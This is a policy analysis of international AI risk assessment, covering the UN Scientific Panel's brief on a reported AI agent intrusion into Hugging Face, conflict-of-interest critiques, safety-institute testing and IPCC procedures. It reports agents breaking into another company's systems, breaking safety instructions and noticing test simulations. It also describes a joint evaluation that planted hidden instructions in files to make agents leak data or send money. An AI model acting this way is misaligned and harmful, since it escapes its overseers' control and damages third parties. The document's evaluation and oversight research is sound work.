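The brief appeared 72 days after the attack but 26 days after the technical reports. The Panel could not control much of the delay. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to publish its findings but had not said when. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not disclosed everything even after the reports came out. The Panel relied on both companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR (a group that tests AI models), and wider research.

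Four weeks is fast for an international scientific body. Oweke notes that the UN-linked panels on climate and biodiversity take three to seven years to complete an assessment. The brief was also well timed, since it came out as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days later. But a government that wanted to know in July whether the same agents threatened its own hospitals would have learned nothing from the Panel. The Panel can explain an incident while governments are still debating their response, but it is too slow to help in an emergency.

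Speed also has drawbacks. Thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke points out, and the Panel published this one as an "advance unedited version". The press release prints one sentence of a member's statement twice, a harmless slip that suggests haste. The Panel has promised to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones available, so readers will be able to see what it corrects.

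### Are the agents or the companies responsible?

Three of the Umeå critics, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), also objected to the brief. Their paper, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argues that the Panel presents a company's failure as a technical mystery. In their view, the system did what its developers built it to do. The developers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced their norms weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route.

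The critics would put legal liability first. If a company must pay for the damage its agents cause, it has a reason to contain them, and nobody needs to settle how likely a catastrophe is. The Panel considered this option, but the brief warns that courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. That last problem is the most serious for catastrophic risks, since a company cannot pay more than it is worth. It matters much less in a case like this one, where both the company and the victim are known.

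The dispute is partly about language. Tucker and colleagues object to statements such as the claim that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward, because they believe a model's written output only reflects what is plausible given its training data and context. The Panel says in its brief that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". The critics reply that the Panel often forgets this caution.

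Weak security explains how the agents reached another company's systems, and misalignment from their training may explain why they tried. Better barriers would solve the problem if security were the only cause, but if training is also at fault, more capable agents may find ways around them. Liability gives a company a reason to fix both problems but does not show it how.

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, had already raised a similar objection to the Preliminary Report. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also omits it, but describes AI systems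 as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel's definition describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", although companies trained and released them. Salvaggio argues that wording like this makes AI seem to come from nowhere and will carry over into the policies that governments base on the Panel's work.

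The Preliminary Report supports Salvaggio on the definition but not on the broader charge that the people responsible are "effectively absent". The Panel states that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms make many decisions about training data, safeguards and release internally. It also says "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". Salvaggio quotes one such passage, on design decisions as the main cause of harm, but treats it as an exception. The charge is stronger for the workers who label data and moderate content, since the Panel says almost nothing about their working conditions.

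Salvaggio also accuses the Panel of mistaking engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour, which nobody deliberately built in. OpenAI's disclosure, five days after the article, complicates this claim because OpenAI chose the agents' tasks, training and safeguards, but no human directed the intrusion. A company can be responsible for behaviour that it neither intended nor foresaw. The Panel could make this clear by adding developers and their objectives to its definition, without changing its findings about what AI systems do.

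### Pressure from governments and companies

A conflict of interest exists when someone's other interests could affect their judgement, so proving a conflict does not prove that a finding is biased. The Panel may face pressure from governments, companies, the UN bureaucracy and donors, and the evidence differs for each.

The Scientific Panel's formal protections are strongest against government influence. Governments do not approve anything it writes, whereas they approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line. The Scientific Panel's members have the status of UN "experts on mission" and have promised not to accept instructions "from any Government or other source".

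A drawback of this independence is that no outside body makes the Scientific Panel adopt strict rules on conflicts of interest or the preparation of reports. In the climate and biodiversity panels, member governments decide these rules. In the Scientific Panel, Oweke explains, the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write and administer them.

Governments influence the timetable, because the Panel must report in time for each Global Dialogue. The first deadline left little time for outside review, but there is no documented case of a government changing a finding.

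The links with companies are easier to document. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms, some of which face accusations of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. These members have a clear conflict of interest when the Panel assesses their employers or competitors. A promise to refuse instructions does not remove that conflict, because employees can know what would hurt their company without being told.

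The presence of four members from industry does not by itself show that they have softened the Panel's findings. The Preliminary Report criticises the concentration of power in AI firms and describes developers' current ability to prevent misuse as insufficient, which a Panel captured by industry would be unlikely to do. Members from industry also know how companies build and test models, and the Panel needs that knowledge.

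Candidates had to disclose their interests when they applied, but the Preliminary Report contains no declarations for individual members, which makes conflicts of interest harder for readers to judge. Tucker and colleagues compare this with other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes members' disclosure forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

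### Pressure from the UN and donors

Many governments also distrusted the UN bureaucracy. Oweke describes UN bodies that compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds, lobby governments against one another and interpret rules to suit themselves. Governments wanted the UN to give the Panel only administrative and logistical help. They did not want to leave the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone, so they drew on a wider group of UN bodies that work on AI.

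That office, headed by Gill, nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, and its staff also raise the Panel's funds. Tucker and colleagues see this as a structural problem because the office has its own policy mandate.

The Preliminary Report describes one safeguard for the Panel's independence. The three UN University staff members who helped to draft and edit the text answer to the Panel on content and to their university only on administrative matters, though they must follow the secretariat's timelines and share their drafts with it. Nine other officials from five UN bodies served as rapporteurs, but the Preliminary Report does not explain what they did or whom they answered to.

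Some of the Panel's passages match the UN's institutional interests. The Panel starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for risks of this scale. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous dialogue between companies, governments and scientists, and writes that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help" poorer countries. An article in Tech Policy Press describes the fund as the Panel's "proposed response" to inequality in AI, which overstates a brief and tentative remark. These passages may reflect what the members believe, and nothing shows that UN staff asked for them. But because the Panel must avoid prescribing policy, it would be safer leaving out endorsements of its parent organisation.

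Donors matter because the General Assembly gave the Panel no new money. The Preliminary Report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. It doesn't state how much each gave, which contributions were money and which were in kind, or whether the donors set conditions. Spain also co-led the negotiations that created the Panel.

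The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation founded by eBay's co-founder Pierre Omidyar, is a donor to the Panel. It disclosed an investment in Anthropic in April 2024, according to *The Guardian's Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest*, by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative US outlet. An Anthropic model is the Panel's main example of dangerous hacking abilities. It is hard to say which way such an interest would bias the Panel, since a warning about a model's power can both invite regulation and advertise the product.

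Four days after the thematic brief, the British outlet Byline Times published a broader investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). It reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The acknowledgement makes the concern harder to dismiss as speculation, but it is not an admission that donors influenced the Panel's conclusions. Before the investigation, Tucker and colleagues had stressed that the donor list was not evidence of capture.

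The critics have ties of their own, which they disclose. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both Umeå critiques and Salvaggio's, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Most people who know this field well have some connection to it, so excluding everyone with a conflict would leave the Panel short of experts.

Tucker and colleagues propose published declarations of interests, a standing committee on conflicts, and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular report, and they want the scientific work kept firmly separate from the secretariat. Changes to the funding and the secretariat would need the support of governments and UN officials, but the Panel's members could publish their own declarations of interests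 without it.

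## Who assesses and tests AI across borders outside the UN?

The Scientific Panel reviews research but cannot test AI models, and at least one other international group wrote such a review before it did. Several arrangements outside the UN already assess AI risks, test models or collect company disclosures. They all have fewer member countries than the UN, but some of their members can examine AI systems directly.

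### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific review of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the Scientific Panel, has led the resulting series of reports from the start. The encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report* dates the first edition to 29 January 2025 and the second to 3 February 2026.

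Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, had more than 30 writers, led by Bengio. The writers had full discretion over its content. Specialists commented on early drafts, and the combined draft then went to senior scientists, about 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. A company could point out an error in a passage about its own model, but the writers decided whether to change the text. The Scientific Panel's Preliminary Report, by contrast, lists no outside reviewers.

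Governments take part through an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one adviser, according to Bengio and colleagues. Australia's adviser, for example, is a research director at its national science agency. The advisers give technical feedback and do not endorse any policy. China, India, Brazil and Kenya nominated advisers, but the United States is not listed. The encyclopedia article cites a Time story headlined "U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report".

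Britain does much of the administrative work. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat come from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The other five come from Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works. The British government also owns the copyright. This arrangement is efficient, but the series would need a new host if a future British government lost interest.

Like the Scientific Panel, the International AI Safety Report is limited to reviewing existing research and has no right to examine models. It deals with uncertainty somewhat better than the Panel, since the 2026 edition uses forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. That edition describes it as plausible that AI progress through 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

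Annual editions also go out of date quickly. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave this as their reason for publishing a shorter update in October 2025. A second update covered how developers and governments manage risks. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Tanner and colleagues report the Scientific Panel's estimate that the length of software tasks agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, tasks would grow from half an hour to between 100 minutes and four hours within a year.

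### One chair for two reports

Bengio's double role has helped divide the work. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the Scientific Panel, which has a broader task. The Panel had to write its first report quickly, so it helped to have a co-chair who had already led a similar project.

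The disadvantage is that the two reports are less independent of each other than they look. Participants in the Brookings forum saw growing agreement among international bodies about AI risks, and attributed part of it to the issues the two reports share. If Bengio overestimates or overlooks a risk, both reports could repeat the mistake, and readers might take the repetition for confirmation.

Bengio is also a public advocate. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said in September 2026 that AI agents had acted in "unacceptably dangerous ways" and that companies had no convincing technical solutions. Both reports avoid recommending policies, but a government that dislikes the speech could use it to dismiss both. The problem is greater for the International AI Safety Report because he has ultimate responsibility for its text as chair, while he shares the chair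 of the Scientific Panel with Maria Ressa and works with 38 other members.

### What testing requires

Testing a model requires access to it, skilled staff and secure computers, none of which the Scientific Panel's mandate provides.

Anyone can put questions to a public chatbot, but its safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do. To find out how much the model could help a determined attacker, testers may need a version without those safeguards. If the model is unreleased, only the developer can provide it. Testers' access can also depend partly on a foreign government. In October 2026 Washington dropped a request that American companies withhold new models from AISI (Linford 2026, *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*).

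Testers' skill matters because a model's score depends on how they use the model. A model may fail a task when given one short instruction but solve it with better tools, more time and several attempts. An inexperienced team can therefore conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

Testers need secure computers partly because their materials can be dangerous. A good set of questions about biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and the questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold such details. The agents themselves are another reason for security, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

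### The network of AI safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Union have institutes or offices that test AI models and cooperate in an international network. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The ten members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members contribute their own staff and tools to joint projects.

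The network has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, a pilot in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, and compared how their choices of settings affected the results. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested AI agents. Every member except the United States took part. Britain led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

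To test for fraud and leaks, the teams prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were requests to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. Others contained a trap, such as a password among the messages the agent was supposed to post online.

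Singapore ran the tests with simulated tools so that no agent could cause real damage. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges, while people who knew each language marked the results separately. The report does not name the models, but two had closed weights, which the developer keeps private, and two had open weights, which anyone can download.

| Model | Role | Result across the nine languages |
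|---|---|---|
| A, larger, closed weights | Agent | Passed 33% to 57% of tasks, 46% on average |
| B, smaller, open weights | Agent | Passed 14% to 35% of tasks, 23% on average |
| C, large, closed weights | Judge | Disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks |
| D, smaller, open weights | Judge | Disagreed with people on 23% to 41% of tasks |

An agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request, or by being unable to use the tools in a harmless task. In English, roughly 30% of harmless tasks went wrong in execution. The low pass rates therefore reflect both harmful behavior and incompetence, so a more capable agent might score better without being any more cautious.

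The AI judges were usually too lenient, and they rated one request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Their ratings differed from human ratings most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so countries where people speak these languages have the most reason to distrust automated tests. The safety of the agents themselves showed no consistent pattern across languages.

Seah and colleagues acknowledge the exercise's weaknesses. Each result comes from a single run, a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks, and some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. The main aim was to improve testing methods, and the exercise did so by showing how translation errors, ambiguous tasks and unrealistic tools distort results. But a government cannot use scores for unnamed models to decide whether a particular product is safe. Withholding the models' names is also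 hard to reconcile with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which calls for transparent and reproducible assessments.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

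### Company reports and incident records

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies and whose funding comes from their governments, gathers information but does not test models. Its incident monitor collects cases of harm from news reports and sorts them by type. This can reveal patterns across countries, such as a rise in a certain kind of fraud, but it misses incidents that journalists never hear about. Heavy press coverage in one country can also make AI look more dangerous there than elsewhere.

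The OECD also runs the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large, rich democracies, started in 2023. Companies that choose to take part answer questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Readers can compare the answers but cannot tell from them whether a company follows its own procedures, because the framework gives the OECD no access to models or internal records.

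The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the new version draws on more data sources, and its supporters are encouraging wider use of the OECD's categories for incidents. Common categories matter because two countries cannot combine their records if one counts a failed cyberattack as an incident and the other does not. Political interest seems weaker among G7 leaders. When they met in France a month later, they had lunch with AI executives and discussed incident sharing, but their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

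### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Participants in the Brookings forum correctly noted that no Western country had signed. They also described African participation as low, although African countries made up more than a third of the signatories.

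Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. By November there were 38 founding members, according to a Xinhua report by 曹 and 孙 (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. China was the first to ratify the agreement, which needs three ratifications to take effect.

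WAICO is an independent organisation outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Its agreement says that it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sets out what the agreement contains. Article 2 lists four purposes, one of which is to address AI risks together and promote safe and trustworthy AI. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and gives it these functions:

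- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them;
- helping countries to build AI capacity;
- aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice;
- cooperating on research and open-source software;
- promoting global AI governance in line with the UN's work, and working with other international organisations.

Risk is therefore among WAICO's purposes, but its listed functions include neither assessment nor evaluation. Work on standards could lead members to agree on testing methods. WAICO's decision-making Council may also create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a scientific committee without a new treaty. So far China has emphasised other goals. Its foreign ministry said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

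China has no formal veto. The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend, so if all 38 countries ratify, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of those could carry a decision. China will probably still have more influence than its one vote gives it, because it is the founder, the host and the leading AI power among the members.

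WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union. It may also earn money from projects and accept contributions from companies and individuals, as long as the Council approves them and they do not distort its work. If WAICO began to assess risks, it would need stricter rules for money from developers whose systems it examined.

A Chinese project separate from WAICO comes closer to testing. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate models, which shows that Chinese institutions are interested in international evaluation.

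### Proposals for a joint laboratory

Some researchers and politicians want governments to go further and fund a shared AI laboratory. They often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where many countries share machines that few could afford alone. The name covers two different ideas. A safety laboratory, like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023, would study and test models that companies have built, while a development laboratory would build frontier models itself.

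The main argument for either is scale. A small country cannot hire a full team of specialists in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning, but 30 countries could share one. The staff would not depend on an AI company for their salaries, and all the members would see the same results. Kenya's part in the third joint exercise is a small example. Its institute wrote new tasks on fraud and contributed expertise in Kiswahili, and in return took part in tests it did not have to run alone.

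The main argument against a safety laboratory is that funding would not give it access to unreleased models. Developers would still decide whether to hand them over, and they would have good reason to hesitate if the staff came from rival countries. The US government was for a time unwilling to let American companies share new models even with Britain, a close ally. It would hardly be more willing to let them share with a laboratory that had Chinese members, but excluding China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers.

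A development laboratory would own its models, so it would not have to ask for access. But it would have to keep up with companies that, according to Bengio and colleagues, have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. It could also become another competitor in the race whose risks it was supposed to reduce. If it discovered how to make a model better at cyberattacks, it could not safely publish the finding, whereas physicists at CERN can publish nearly everything they find.

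A safety laboratory could start with open-weight models, which it could test without the developer's permission. This would help countries whose companies and public services rely on such models. It would reveal little about the closed models that developers are still testing internally, such as the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

### Do the bodies check one another?

Separate bodies can correct each other's mistakes only if they work independently. The testing network is the best example. In its third exercise, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English results, while France and South Korea ran their own variations of the test. The International AI Safety Report and the Scientific Panel are a weaker check on each other, because they share a leader and often have to rely on the same company disclosures.

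Little of this work is outright duplication. The two scientific reports overlap the most, though they have begun to cover different parts of the subject. The OECD collects disclosures, the network develops tests, and WAICO so far promises mainly development and trade. The two leading AI powers seldom take part in the same work, which is a bigger problem than duplication.

| Body | United States | China | Does it test models? |
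|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Voted against its membership | Voted in favour | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Nominated no adviser | Nominated an adviser | No |
| Testing network | Member, but absent from the third exercise | Not a member | Yes |
| OECD and G7 reporting | Member of both | Member of neither | No |
| WAICO | Has not signed | Founder and host | Not among its functions |

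No body in the table both tests models and includes China. If American and Chinese institutes reached different conclusions about the same model, other governments would have no joint test to settle the question and might believe the side they already trusted.

Some countries have ties to both groups, however. Kenya belongs to the testing network and has signed the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan has also signed the agreement, and in June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Such countries can pass methods and findings between the two groups, but each additional body takes up more of their few AI specialists' time. Some participants in the Brookings forum feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together deepen the division. One speaker there thought the UN could best help by coordinating existing bodies instead of creating new frameworks.

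## What does the climate panel teach about scientific assessment?

The Scientific Panel is less than a year old, so nobody can yet judge how well it will withstand years of political pressure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has worked under such pressure since 1988, and people who want an international panel on AI often use it as a model. Like the Scientific Panel, the IPCC reviews existing research and does not prescribe policy. But it needs governments' agreement at several stages, which gives its findings political weight but also lets governments obstruct its work.

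In each cycle, IPCC authors write three main reports: on the physical science of climate change, on its impacts and how people can adapt, and on mitigation, which means limiting emissions. A synthesis report then combines them.

### How the IPCC writes a report

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments control the start and end of an assessment, and scientists do most of the work in between.

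1. **Scoping.** Experts meet to draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to prepare the report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget.
2. **Choosing authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected officers select from these lists and can add others. Each team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.
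3. **First draft and expert review.** The authors rely mainly on peer-reviewed research and must identify competing views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment.
4. **Second draft and government review.** Governments and experts have at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft. Each government sends a single set of comments.
5. **Final draft.** The authors revise the text in consultation with review editors, normally two to four for each chapter. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
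6. **Approval.** Government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until they agree on it. The authors advise them on whether the wording still matches the chapters.

Governments "accept" the chapters without negotiating them in this way. According to the IPCC (2024), acceptance means that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. After acceptance, the authors may change the chapters only to make minor edits or to bring them into line with the approved summary. A negotiated summary can therefore lead to changes in the underlying scientific chapters, although the authors must list these changes in writing.

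Line-by-line approval is slow. The IPCC sets aside five to seven working days for governments to approve the synthesis report's five-to-ten-page summary and to adopt the longer text it summarizes section by section.

### Confidence and likelihood

Unlike the Scientific Panel, the IPCC defines the words it uses for uncertainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for IPCC authors to use.

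Confidence describes how sure the authors are that a finding is valid. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and combine these into one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood is the probability that something happens or is true. For example, someone who has rolled a die thousands of times can have very high confidence that the next roll is unlikely to be a six.

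| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors should use a likelihood term only when their confidence is high or very high. They should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely an outcome is.

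In its Preliminary Report, the Scientific Panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain autonomy. Authors following the IPCC guidance would first separate the claims that rest on different evidence. They might write:

- Current AI agents sometimes break explicit safety instructions to complete a task (medium evidence, high agreement, high confidence).
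- An agent that gained full control of a hospital's network could shut down its computer systems (robust evidence, high agreement, very high confidence).
- AI agents will escape human control and cause severe, lasting harm (limited evidence, low agreement, no confidence level or likelihood assigned).

The authors would have to justify each rating in the chapter. For the claim about safety instructions, they could cite laboratory tests and the Hugging Face incident, and explain that they rated the evidence "medium" because much of it comes from a few developers. The claim about the hospital is about what would follow if an agent gained control, not how likely that is. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend rating causes and effects separately, especially when the consequences would be serious.

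None of these claims includes a likelihood, because none rests on a measured rate. Suppose testers put 20 different agents through the same shutdown test and 19 break the rules. The observed rate is 95%, but with so few agents the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Assessors could call it "likely" that another agent of this kind would break the rules in that test, because the whole range lies above 66%, but "very likely" would overstate the result.

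A government could act on the separated claims more easily than on the Panel's original sentence. It would have good reason to restrict agents' access to hospital networks now, and it would know that there is no estimate for a catastrophe because the risk is unknown, not because the risk is low.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them. This would help with the "smoothed" consensus that Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticised in the Preliminary Report. The Scientific Panel could adopt both scales and this procedure without any government's approval.

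### What approval buys

When governments have approved every line of a summary, negotiators can start from a shared account of the science. A government that later rejects a finding also has to explain why its delegates agreed to it. *Q&A* (Keating, 2026) reports that the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, has received credit for informing the temperature goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement. The Scientific Panel's findings lack this kind of support because no government has agreed to any of them.

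Approving findings makes it awkward for a government to disown them later, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. US delegates helped approve the IPCC's earlier summaries, but in January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the US government to stop participating in and funding 66 international bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). IISD reports that the list includes the IPCC and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature. The administration called the 66 bodies "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*.

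Trump later went further and claimed on social media that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. Yandell (2026) explains in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* that this was false. Trump was probably distorting a new set of emissions scenarios that other scientists had proposed.

The US withdrawal from the IPCC may be easy to reverse. Under the panel's rules, every country in the UN or the World Meteorological Organization is a member, so a later president could apparently bring the US back by sending delegates and money again.

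### What approval costs

The most obvious drawback is slowness. According to Oweke, an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, while an IPBES assessment takes about three. IPBES governments also approve summaries line by line and only accept the chapters, according to the IPBES guide to assessments, so line-by-line approval doesn't by itself require a cycle as long as the IPCC's. The IPCC also has to coordinate three very large reports, each with two rounds of review, and then combine them.

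Government approval can also weaken the wording. Some oil-producing countries, for example, have opposed references to "fossil fuel" in IPCC texts. Authors can object when a proposed sentence contradicts their chapters, but they have more difficulty stopping governments from omitting an inconvenient finding or making it vaguer. The finding usually remains in the chapters, where specialists will see it, but ministers are probably too busy to read them.

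A more serious problem, evident in the current assessment cycle, is that governments can stall the IPCC without disputing any scientific finding, because they also have to agree on its schedule and budget.

### Six meetings without a timetable

The IPCC's seventh cycle began in July 2023. Governments agreed in January 2024 to publish the synthesis report in 2029, but they have failed at six meetings to agree on dates for the three main reports. After the latest failure, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, IPCC chair Jim Skea spoke of a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

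Governments disagree over whether all three reports should appear in time for the next global stocktake, a formal review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The stocktake ends at a climate summit in late 2028 and should inform countries' next emissions targets. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by then. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that more time would protect scientific quality, make drafts easier to review and let more countries take part.

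Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

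The physical science report would appear at almost the same time under every option. The dispute is about when to publish the reports on impacts and mitigation, which bear most directly on who should pay for adaptation and who should cut emissions. Governments have argued about the schedule for almost three years, even though the earliest and latest dates for the mitigation report are only ten months apart.

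The case for a slower timetable has some merit. The IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, and Bomzan points out that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even the fastest options would deliver two of the three reports after that. But the least developed countries, which have some of the smallest delegations, mostly want the faster schedule. This weakens the claim that delay is mainly meant to help countries with few experts.

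Skea had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed on dates by the end of 2026. At a resumed online session in December, governments postponed the question until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). In a body that works by consensus, failing to decide favours members who prefer delay, so the governments that wanted a slower schedule have probably got it without winning an argument or a vote.

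The dispute also spread to the budget, because some governments thought that some spending plans favoured a particular timetable. The US withdrawal had already put the budget under significant pressure by March, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, said that without an agreed budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. In early December, less than a month before the deadline, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027. Skea called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part in that session, after more than 30 had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections.

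The Scientific Panel is less exposed to this kind of obstruction because governments do not negotiate the schedule, outline or findings of each report. But it still depends on donors and the General Assembly.

### Ozone assessments that led to action

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, requires states to limit the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people, animals and plants from ultraviolet radiation. These chemicals include the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 6 requires the treaty's members to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene panels of experts before each review.

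There are three such panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the state of the ozone layer, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects health and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examines which substitutes for harmful chemicals exist, how well they work and what they cost. It reports every year and answers specific questions from governments. Governments do not approve any of the panels' reports line by line.

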